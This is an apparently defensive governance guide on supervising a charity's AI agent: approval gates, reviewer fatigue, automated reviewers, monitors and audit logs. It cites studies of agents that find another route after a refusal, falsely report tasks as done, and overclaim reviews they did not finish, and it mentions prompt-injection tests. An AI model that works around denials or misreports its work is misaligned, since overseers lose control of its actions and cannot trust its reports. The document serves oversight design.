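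Organisations that spend US federal grants must also establish, document and maintain effective internal control under the eCFR's *§ 200.303 Internal controls*, part of the official code of federal regulations. Those controls "should align" with either COSO's general framework or the government's own standards, known as the Green Book. OpenGrants warns that people regularly misread "should align". In these rules, "must" means an approach is required and "should" means it is recommended.

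The requirement to segregate duties comes from the two frameworks. This section doesn't name it, although Graduate School USA describes it as one of the most essential controls identified under the section. OMB's *Part 6 Internal Control* (2025), audit guidance from the White House budget office, gives grant holders examples of controls for each type of grant requirement.

These rules may change. OMB and 41 other federal bodies proposed amendments on 29 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance Proposed Rule Summary* (2026), by the US law firm Brownstein, says the proposal would add or revise requirements for internal controls and payment documents. A grant holder should check which version applies to its award before designing an agent's permissions.

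### Restricted funds

Money that a donor or funder gives for a purpose narrower than the charity's own, such as housing advice, is a restricted fund. The charity may spend it only on that purpose and must show it separately in the accounts. An agent can break these rules even if every payment goes to the right recipient.

Suppose half the leaflets in the £4,800 order were about housing and half about debt, and the charity has a £60,000 grant for housing advice. The grant should pay £2,400 and general funds the rest. If the agent charges the whole bill to the grant, the payment is still correct, the supplier is genuine and the bank reconciliation balances, but the report to the funder overstates spending on the grant by £2,400. The charity keeps the money from every fund in a single bank account, so the mistake doesn't show on the bank statement.

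The best place to prevent a wrong split between funds is the purchase order. The staff member who orders the leaflets knows what they are for and can record the split on the order. The agent then copies it to the bill instead of guessing it from the word "leaflets". If an order has no fund on it, the agent should leave the bill uncoded and ask.

Holders of US federal grants must keep similar records. The eCFR's *§ 200.302 Financial management* requires them to identify the source and use of each award's money, support their records with source documents and compare spending with the award's budget. An agent can assemble those documents and prepare the comparison.

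The AI should not be able to move costs between funds. A transfer can make an overspent grant look on budget, and because no money leaves the bank, neither the payment cap nor the allow list will stop it. The finance officer should approve each transfer and record why the second fund is allowed to cover the cost.

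## When should a person approve an action, and does approval work?

Some of an agent's actions are useful but risky enough that a person should check each one first. At the example charity, these include changing a client's address in response to an email and removing a donor record that looks like a duplicate. An approval gate holds the action until a person has checked it, but it prevents harm only if that person notices what is wrong, and recent tests suggest that people often don't.

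### How an approval gate works

Suppose an email asks the charity to change Mrs Khan's address, and the agent produces a request to update her record. The connector stores the request instead of passing it to the client database. Mrs Khan's caseworker then sees a screen showing the old and new addresses, the client's reference number and the email that prompted the request. The software should build this screen from the stored request and the database, not from the agent's summary.

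The connector sends the stored request to the database unchanged if the caseworker approves it, and does not send it if she refuses. Either way, the software records her name, the time, her decision and what the screen showed. If the address later turns out to be wrong, the charity can tell whether she overlooked the error or could not have seen it.

If Mrs Khan doesn't answer an approval request, the software should treat her silence as a refusal. A request made at six on a Friday evening might expire at the end of Monday, and the agent can ask again if she still needs the change. This can delay urgent work, so staff should handle anything due that night themselves.

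A refusal also has to stop the agent from trying to make the same change another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a denial. If the caseworker refuses the address change, the agent might put the new address in a comments field, where a colleague could find and use it. The connector can prevent this by blocking all the agent's changes to Mrs Khan's record until the caseworker lifts the block.

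The wording of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups. A caseworker asked to approve "update client 2217, field 14" would have the same trouble. "Letters about Mrs Khan's debts will go to 8 Mill Lane from today" would tell her what she is agreeing to. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether anyone could undo the action.

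A request can look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before it. An agent might open the records of 30 clients in debt and then ask to email a spreadsheet to a partner organisation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval screens that show earlier steps alongside their combined consequence. At the charity, any request to send a file should list the records that the agent opened during the same task.

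### Who decides when approval is needed

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when it needs human approval. If an agent has confused two women called Mrs Khan, a person needs to check the address change, but the same mistake will probably lead the agent to classify the change as routine. The agent can still ask for extra approvals when it is unsure, as long as it can't waive any.

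The agencies give deleting critical records and sending data out of the network as examples of actions that need approval. They also want the system to hold any request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

The charity has scored actions for impact, likelihood and reversibility to decide which ones need approval. It also needs a rule for actions that nobody has scored. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that checks each action against a list of forbidden actions, then a list of permitted ones, and sends everything else to a person. If the database supplier later adds a "merge records" operation, it will be on neither list, so the agent will need approval to use it.

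### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has the most detailed official advice on approval. IMDA issued it in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current text, version 1.5, includes a further update dated 5 June and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

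| Dimension | What IMDA recommends | An example at the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and bound the risks upfront | Choose suitable tasks and limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy | The agent can't release payments |
| Make humans meaningfully accountable | Allocate responsibilities and require approval at significant points | The caseworker approves changes to her own clients' records |
| Implement technical controls and processes | Test the agent before use, introduce it gradually and monitor it | Staff try out the agent on a masked copy of the records |
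| Enable end-user responsibility | Tell users what the agent can do and train them to oversee it | A new volunteer learns which requests to question |

IMDA suggests approval checkpoints for four kinds of action: high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data; irreversible ones, such as sending a message or making a payment; unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's task; and anything a user has asked to be consulted about. The charity can list most of these in advance, but it needs a trigger for unusual behaviour, such as an attempt to open more than 20 records in one task.

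IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear, without long logs. It suggests letting people edit a complex plan before they approve it. It also recommends denying actions by default when reviewers are unreachable, or when an agent tries something new that no approval policy covers. Denying by default is stricter than sending every unlisted action to a person, and is probably easier for a small charity to manage.

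The framework warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has performed well. IMDA recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures and checking that they know enough about the subject to judge the agent's work. Reviewers also need to know that an agent's written reasoning may not accurately explain what it did.

Organisations can check whether reviewers are paying attention by tracking how often they reject or modify actions and how quickly they respond. The rejection rate is less useful when errors are rare. If one request in 200 is wrong, a perfect reviewer at the charity would reject four of the 800 requests in a 20-day month. With so few cases, it would be hard to tell that reviewer from a colleague who approved everything. Response times would be more informative, because someone who takes five seconds per request gets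 through a day's 40 in less than four minutes.

The framework includes a case study of Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that uses an agent for its own IT requests. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The division is sensible, but the case study gives no figure for how many bad fixes the engineers stopped.

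### What 40 requests a day cost

Reviewing the charity's 40 daily requests at two minutes each takes staff 80 minutes a day, or about 333 hours over a year of 250 working days. If one in 200 of the year's 10,000 requests is wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of those 50 wrong requests stops 40 and lets ten through.

The charity therefore spends a little over eight hours of staff time for each wrong action it stops. This is worthwhile if the action would have disclosed a client's history to a stranger, but not if it would have sent a donor a duplicate thank-you letter.

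The 80% is an assumption, and one large experiment produced a much lower figure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, which had no effect if approved.

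They also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer that Anthropic tested on the same commands blocked 89%. The table applies these rates to the charity's 50 wrong requests a year.

| Reviewer | Share of wrong requests caught | Wrong requests that pass in a year |
|---|---|---|
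| The charity's assumed reviewer | 80% | 10 |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | About 17% | About 42 |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | About 43 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | About 48 |
| Anthropic's automated reviewer | 89% | 5 or 6 |

A caseworker would probably do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and would lose nothing if a command did damage. She knows Mrs Khan and would have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making its automated reviewer the default. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 80% is so large that the charity shouldn't rely on the higher figure without testing its own staff.

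### How often people approve

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. At the charity's assumed error rate, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests.

Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

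People seem to become more permissive with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be supervising the agent generally instead of approving each step, which could be reasonable for code that they can easily restore. It would be much less suitable for a charity's emails, because interrupting the agent doesn't undo a message it has already sent.

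Frequent approval may reflect growing trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that it may also reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. Even if staff have approved the last 500 requests, a charity should therefore find out whether they were reading them before it removes the approval gate.

### When people follow wrong advice

A reviewer can read a request carefully and still defer to the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

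If the charity's approval screen lets staff approve with one click but makes them fill in a form to refuse, tired staff will approve more bad requests. IMDA suggests that reviewers of high-risk actions could give a written reason before approving or rejecting, but the experiment suggests that the charity should ask for a reason only when someone approves.

Specialists make this mistake too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold. This corrected 29 errors but overturned 38 correct judgements, about 7% of all assessments. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so 7% is not the rate at which the experts accepted wrong advice. These reversals were not more common under time pressure,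 but the resulting errors seemed to be larger. The study had too little suitable data to test these differences formally.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. If 30% of the public followed a piece of wrong advice, about 14% of comparable cadets would. The size of the difference is uncertain, and the study can't show whether training caused it, because cadets differ from the public in many other ways. A background in AI made no clear difference.

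The evidence for automation bias is weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't, and all four used experts on realistic tasks. Many of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the outcome, such as people paid to guess whether a criminal would reoffend. This is a good reason to have caseworkers approve changes for their own clients. A manager who handled all 40 requests would know less about each case and be more likely to tire.

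### Software that reviews the agent

If people approve too readily, another AI system could check the agent's actions. Anthropic built one for Claude Code's auto mode. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip this check. For riskier actions, a reviewing model receives the user's messages and the proposed action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to allow something harmful. It also doesn't receive the results from the agent's tools, because they might contain hostile text.

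The reviewing model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons step by step only about actions it has flagged. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. It stops and asks a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic and the testing company Apollo Research measured how often the reviewer failed.

| Test material | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
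|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded its user's request | 17% | Not applicable |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Not applicable | 0.4% |
| Apollo's invented attacks, after Anthropic improved the reviewer | 7% | Not reported |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for a charity because it comes from agents that were trying to help. It is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The design trades off misses against false alarms. With the quick decision alone, the reviewer missed 6.6% of these actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones.

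In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. At the charity, a caseworker might ask the agent to "tidy up Mrs Khan's file". A reviewer could take this as consent to delete an old record when the caseworker only wanted the spelling corrected. Anthropic says auto mode isn't a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

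Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with paid testers, because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

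Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves, so the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer adds.

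These results come mainly from software work. An automated reviewer that recognises a destructive command may have no information showing that a particular client's former partner must not learn her address. The charity should keep human approval for its gated actions and could use an automated reviewer for the 360 daily actions that nobody checks in advance. At Anthropic's false alarm rate, the reviewer would wrongly block one or two of these a day.

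A supplier may change which actions need a person's approval without the charity asking. In an October 2026 update, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans, including its Team plan. A charity on that plan should check its settings, because actions that used to need a caseworker's approval might now go ahead after an automated check. An approval step in the charity's own connector would still apply to those actions.

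### Would fewer or better requests help?

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Suppose half the charity's requests are for actions that staff could easily correct, and errors are equally common in both halves. If the charity stops requiring approval for the easily corrected half, 25 minor errors a year will go through without review. The reviewer can then spend four minutes on each remaining request instead of two. If this raises her catch rate from 80% to 90%, the number of serious errors that pass falls from five a year to two or three. If it doesn't, the charity is no better protected against serious errors and has more minor ones to correct.

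Anthropic's experiment indirectly supports this remedy, since testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. It doesn't show how much a particular charity would gain by removing gates. Sharing the requests among staff would also reduce each person's burden. Five caseworkers would have eight requests each, whereas the testers did worst after 50.

Staff could also set some of the rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies this approach with people without a professional software background. They write plain-language rules about consequences, which the study compares with approval of each action and with automated review. A caseworker might write "ask me before anything leaves the charity". Such rules can add to the charity's gates, but staff shouldn't be able to use them to remove any.

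**Approving a whole plan.** The fundraiser could approve the wording, recipients and gift amounts for all 30 thank-you emails together, instead of approving the emails one at a time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the coding agent Devin has a checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code. The charity could similarly have the fundraiser check the completed batch before it goes out. The connector must reject anything outside the approved plan, such as an email to a 31st recipient.

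Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that people think harder about plans, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they have found an error. Approving a whole plan in advance doesn't work well for email enquiries, because the agent can't plan its reply before it has read the email.

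The charity could test its reviewers by adding two false requests a week to the queue, such as an address change for the wrong Mrs Khan. The software would discard them whatever the reviewer decided. After ten weeks, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors should have caught about 16 of the 20, while someone with the Anthropic testers' catch rate would have caught about three. The charity can't measure this from real errors, because it doesn't know how many it has missed.

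Anthropic's experiment used the same method, so there is good evidence that planted errors can reveal inattention. Each tester saw only one planted error, so the experiment doesn't show whether planting them regularly makes people more careful. The charity should tell staff that it plants errors, and should tell them soon afterwards about any they missed.

If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors independently, only 4% get past both. If each caught errors at the rate the Anthropic testers did, about 75% would get past both. Real reviewers are also unlikely to be independent, since someone who can see a colleague's approval has a reason to check less carefully. The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

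The Australian Signals Directorate recommends both human approval and agreement between several agents for high-stakes actions, but this is expert advice without test results. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check of pairing a person with an automated reviewer. Testers clicking through prompts added almost nothing, catching only six commands that the software had missed. The testers and the software together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the software alone.

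The charity should therefore reserve second reviews for rare actions that are worth several minutes of attention, such as an email to every donor. Checking four such emails a year, at 15 minutes each, would take the second person one hour.

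## What should be recorded, and who checks it?

Most of the agent's actions at the charity go ahead without approval, and the people who approve the rest miss some errors. Staff can find errors afterwards only if the charity keeps a record of what happened and somebody reads it.

### What each log entry needs

When a caseworker approves the change to Mrs Khan's address, the entry in the audit log could contain these details.

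| Field | Example | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and task number | 10:42:07, task 3181 | Which other entries belong to the same task |
| Agent and version | Enquiries agent 2.4, and the model it ran on | Whether a fault began with an update |
| Person | The caseworker | Who can explain what she wanted |
| Request | "Update her address and confirm" | Whether the agent did more than she asked |
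| Material read | The identifier of the client's email | Where a hidden instruction could have come from |
| Tool and inputs | "Update address", client 2217 | What the agent tried to do, and to whose record |
| Permission | The token's reference number and its scope | Why the database allowed the change |
| Approval | The caseworker, 10:41:50, for this exact change | Whether a person agreed to it |
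| Result | The database's reply: saved as version 5 of the record | Whether the change happened |

The log should hold the token's reference number but never the token itself, because anyone who read the log could then use it.

A tool's inputs matter as much as its name, since a record that says "sent an email" means little without the recipient. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft standard from the IETF, an internet standards body, requires audit records to include the requested action but doesn't require details such as its recipient. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, but it doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim about an agent.

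According to compliance guidance cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), the software should write each log entry when the event happens, not reconstruct it when the task ends. Otherwise, an agent that crashes halfway through could leave no record of what it had done.

Many logs lack some of these fields. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods usually record inputs and results, but less often record permissions or the agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log reasoning as well, including the plans an agent rejected. That can help an investigator, though IMDA warns that such reasoning isn't always accurate.

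### Why the agent's own report is not evidence

After the address change, the agent may send the caseworker the message "I've updated the record and drafted a confirmation." The model generated that message, which can be false even if no attacker was involved.

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested agents built on seven models with a live data storage service. Each agent had to copy a file to a named site within 30 seconds and confirm that it had arrived. The file didn't arrive in time in 23 of 56 trials, but the agents reported success in 21 of those.

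In 20 of the 21 false reports, the agent had checked something first. Six times it found nothing at the destination and reported success anyway. Five times it took a successfully submitted transfer job as proof that the file had arrived. Four times it looked at the folder's total size instead of the file, and in the other five cases the file arrived late. An agent's statement that it has checked its work is therefore not proof either.

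A separate program that checked the storage service once, when the agent reported, would have missed only one of the 23 failures. But the same check would have missed nine of 16 failed deletions. If the charity deletes a client's record, staff should look for it again the next day, including in the search index.

Most of the other evidence comes from agents that write or review software. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or unsupported by the agent's own records. Many of these claims appeared alongside real work. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the finished code to the wrong place.

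In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents using 12 models to review sets of files. In 68% of runs, the agent read no distinctive line from at least one file. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that had opened every file.

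A report can also be wrong because the agent checked too soon. In a test described in *Incident-Arena* (2026), a database fault came back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent ran a successful check before the fault returned and reported it as fixed. Independent checks of the database caught all 11 false reports.

These tasks were longer or harder than updating an address, so the charity shouldn't expect the same error rates. The errors are still good evidence that the result field must come from the target system, not from the agent's summary.

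### Records the agent does not write

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep their log in a simple file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs. At the charity, the connector should write the log and send each entry to storage that allows new entries but not changes or deletions. The agent's token should give no access to that storage.

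Some products also give each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who checks the codes can detect later changes. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every code, so someone who doesn't control it should keep a copy of the latest one. The charity could email it to its treasurer each month.

Zhao explains that this protects only the entries that exist. If the software never recorded an action, the remaining entries can still form an unbroken chain. To find a missing entry, staff need a second record from a system that every such action must pass through.

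In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent sends an email to a press address. Its log shows that a user clicked to confirm the email in the chat window, and the mail system shows that it was delivered. But the server that issues the firm's formal approvals has no approval on record for it. If the server's records are complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. If the server has lost its records for that hour, nobody can tell whether the email was approved.

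The charity can test its rule that only caseworkers send email by comparing the mail provider's list of sent messages with the log of approvals. It should look for messages sent without approval, which may mean the agent has found another way to send, and for approved messages missing from the list, which may mean a client is still waiting for a reply.

Bank reconciliation is an independent check because the bank writes the statement and the agent can't change it. If £480 left the account on Tuesday but the agent's log shows no payment that day, the finance officer can still find the payment on the bank statement.

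### Live rules, usual behaviour and human review

The charity can check these records in three ways. Live rules test each action against a fixed limit as it happens, and can stop it. The charity can also compare the agent's recent activity with its usual behaviour to detect changes in what it does or how much it does. Finally, a person can periodically read some of the entries and judge whether the actions made sense.

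| System | Live rule: alert on | Comparison: look for | Periodic review: a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Any email sent by the agent's account, or any attempt to change a filter | More drafts than usual to addresses new to the charity | Reads drafts beside the emails that prompted them |
| Client database | More than 20 records in one task, or any attempt to open a protected record | An unusual number of records in a day | Asks whether the task needed the records the agent opened |
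| Donor database | Any attempt to export the file or open bank details | A sudden rise in postcode corrections | Compares some corrections with what donors wrote |
| Accounting package | A payment prepared within 30 days of a change to that supplier's bank details | A supplier whose bills suddenly become larger or more frequent | Follows one bill from the email to the bank |
| Bank | Any payment without a matching approval | Several similar payments to one account | Reconciles the statement with the accounts |
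| Agent's own account | Use of its token from an unknown computer | Activity when no member of staff has given it a task | Compares active tokens with the register |

These indicators have to suit the work. Email to a new address would be suspicious in many offices, but the enquiries mailbox receives messages from strangers every day. A better live rule there would flag any draft addressed to anyone other than the person who wrote in or the client on the record.

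A change to a supplier's bank details and a payment to that supplier are each ordinary, but together they can indicate fraud. The alert rule therefore has to connect the two log entries, which may be days apart. The finance officer can clear the alert by checking that someone phoned the supplier and noted the call.

Blocked attempts also deserve attention, although they do no direct harm. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to prioritise cases where a safeguard stopped the agent or a person refused its request. One blocked attempt to export donor records might be a misunderstanding, but ten in an hour could mean the agent is following a hidden instruction.

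A comparison with usual behaviour needs a baseline. Suppose the agent opens an average of 40 client records a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varies) of eight. An alert set three standard deviations above the average would go off at 64. On a typical day, it would catch a thief who used the agent's token to copy 50 extra records, which the daily cap of 100 would allow, but would miss one who copied 20. If the agent was already misbehaving when staff measured the baseline, they could mistake the fault for normal behaviour.

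### Forty false alarms for one real error

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of wrong actions and flags 2% of correct ones. In a week, the charity's agent takes 2,000 actions, one of which is wrong. The monitor will probably flag that one, but it will also flag about 40 correct actions. Only about one alarm in 45 will be real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, staff will spend more than three hours a week on false ones, and will soon be tempted to dismiss alarms unread.

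The assumed rates are close to those of a real detector. Yang and colleagues built software that compares each claim in a coding agent's report with the record of its work. It caught 87% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of faithful ones. In their test, 91% of its alarms were correct, because roughly one claim in five was unfaithful. If only one claim in 2,000 had been unfaithful, about 2% of its alarms would have been correct. A charity should therefore ask a supplier how many false alarms to expect each week, which a high accuracy figure doesn't show.

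Narrower rules can reduce the burden. The table compares the monitor above with one that flags far fewer actions, assuming 50 wrong actions a year.

| Monitor | Wrong actions caught in a year | False alarms in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 45 | About 40 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 30 | About 2 |

The charity could use the broader monitor for supplier changes and protected client records, where a missed error could be serious and there are fewer actions to flag. The narrower monitor is probably enough for donors' postcodes.

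### How many entries a person has to read

The formula for repeated attacks on the mailbox also works for random samples of the log. If 1% of actions are wrong, a reviewer has to read 299 entries for a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one wrong action, because 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.95.

Reading 15 entries from each of 20 working days gives a monthly sample of 300, which takes five hours at a minute each. This sample size assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If she recognises 80% of them, she needs to read 373 entries. She should choose entries by random number from the whole log, because the first 15 each morning might all be routine appointment checks.

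A clean sample means only that the error rate is probably below 1%, and a 1% rate would mean 20 wrong actions a week. If the true rate is one in 2,000, as the charity assumes, the reviewer would need to check 5,990 entries for a 95% chance of finding an error, which is almost everything the agent does in three weeks.

Random samples are useful for finding common faults, such as an agent that often misreads dates. To find rare but serious faults, the charity should also have someone read every entry of certain kinds, including blocked attempts and changes to suppliers.

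### Can software find errors in a log?

AI models can read far more log entries than a person, but recent tests give mixed results. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, put ten types of fault into five agent systems and asked models to diagnose them from the logs. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault in 24.8% of 250 faulty runs, compared with about 9% for guessing, and reported a fault in three of the 25 runs that had none.

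The model's top three answers included the right diagnosis in 24 of 25 cases where a tool had returned an error, but in only one of 25 where a safeguard had wrongly let a forbidden request through. In those cases, the log showed what looked like an ordinary "pass". Naming the type of fault is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so the overall score may understate how useful such a model would be as an alarm. But the model usually mistook these safeguard failures for runs without any fault, and the charity would worry most about failures of this type.

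The researchers also tried giving models the log of a normal run to compare with the faulty one. One model's detection rate rose by 55 percentage points for faults caused by oversized responses and by 35 points for slow tools. The normal log didn't help with bypassed safeguards, because both logs showed a "pass". The model would have needed information showing that the request was forbidden. For approvals, the charity can avoid this problem with a simple program that compares each approver's name with the list of people allowed to approve.

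A model seems to catch more false claims when it is told what kinds to look for. Yang and colleagues' detector, which checks for particular kinds of false claim, caught 87% of them, whereas the same model caught 60% when simply asked whether it could find any. Access to the target system also matters. Orzechowski and colleagues had a model judge the file transfers from the agent's actions and final answer alone. It accepted none of the 23 failed transfers, but it did not accept 20 of the 33 successful ones either.

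It also matters which errors raise an alarm. *TRAIL* (2025) is an earlier set of agent logs for testing this kind of software. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), it contains 148 logs with 841 marked errors, or almost six per log, and each error is rated low, medium or high impact. A monitor that raised an alarm for every error would be useless to a small charity, even if every alarm were correct.

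### What office and accounting products keep

The records kept by Microsoft's Copilot assistant are an example of what a charity can expect from an office product. Microsoft says its audit log shows which user interacted with Copilot, when and where, and which files, emails or other resources Copilot used to answer. To see the details of a conversation, staff need eDiscovery, a set of search tools meant mainly for legal requests. Microsoft also says the log has gaps. For example, it doesn't identify the user's device or cover Copilot in Teams meetings when transcripts are off.

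How long the records last depends on the licence. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) reports that records of administrative changes to Copilot agents, such as publishing or removing one, last up to 180 days, or up to 365 with an E5 licence. The shorter period may not be enough. In Acciarri and Sullivan's example of a company that overpaid commission, nobody noticed for nine months. By then, a 180-day log would have lost about the first three months of records.

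The charity could export its records each month, but it may need extra licences to do so. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Launches the Copilot Interaction Export API* (2025) found that exporting Copilot conversations required a Copilot licence and an app with a special permission. The app would also need protection, because it could read what staff had typed.

Even a well-established product can keep incomplete audit records. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders*, Copilot's records lacked some details of the files it had used until someone reported the fault and Microsoft fixed it.

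The charity should therefore test each product instead of relying on its description. In the accounting package, the finance officer can create a test supplier, change its phone number through the agent's account and look for the log entry, which should show the agent's name, the time, and the old and new numbers. She should also ask the software vendor how long the package keeps entries, whether a cheaper plan keeps them for less time, and whether she can export them.

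### Long logs and scattered records

Recording more doesn't always make a log more useful. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' long chains of reasoning and extensive background text fill logs with a great deal of text, much of it repetitive or irrelevant. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the full log of a typical run was about as long as a novel. At 50 tasks a day, the charity would collect 50 such logs.

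A summary with one line per step can be enough for routine checks. When Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-v4-pro these shorter logs, it diagnosed about as many faults as with the full logs, at roughly a ninth of the cost. The charity could keep a short entry on each action for two years and the full text for 30 days in case someone needs to investigate.

The directorate also warns about fragmented logs, which can make it impossible to tell which agent or decision caused an error. Even Mrs Khan's request leaves traces in the mailbox, the connector and the client database. Staff can put the entries in order if all three record the task number. Otherwise they have to match entries by time, and the clocks may differ. In summer, for example, a system set to UK time is an hour ahead of one set to universal time.

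### Clients and staff in the log

A log can undo some of the protection that narrow permissions provide. The charity stops its agent from opening enquiries more than 60 working days old, but if the log keeps the text of every email the agent reads, the log will become a second archive of the same enquiries. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log may contain the full task and the personal data the agent retrieved, which makes it a valuable target for thieves.

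Short entries should therefore refer to sensitive material without copying it. Someone with access to the client database and mailbox can find the originals from "Client 2217" and the email's identifier. If the charity later deletes the client's record, the number should no longer lead to her name. For attachments, the log can store a fingerprint of the file, as Zhao's sample entries do. Staff can then confirm which document the agent sent without keeping another copy.

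Conversations with the agent need their own retention period because they may contain client details that staff typed in. Cotton's *Copilot Retention, Auditing and eDiscovery* (2025) explains that Microsoft stores Copilot prompts and answers in hidden folders in users' mailboxes. Microsoft's *Separate Retention policies for Copilots and AI Apps* (2026) announced that organisations could set separate retention periods for these conversations and delete them sooner. Deleting them early protects clients but leaves less evidence if staff discover a fault months later.

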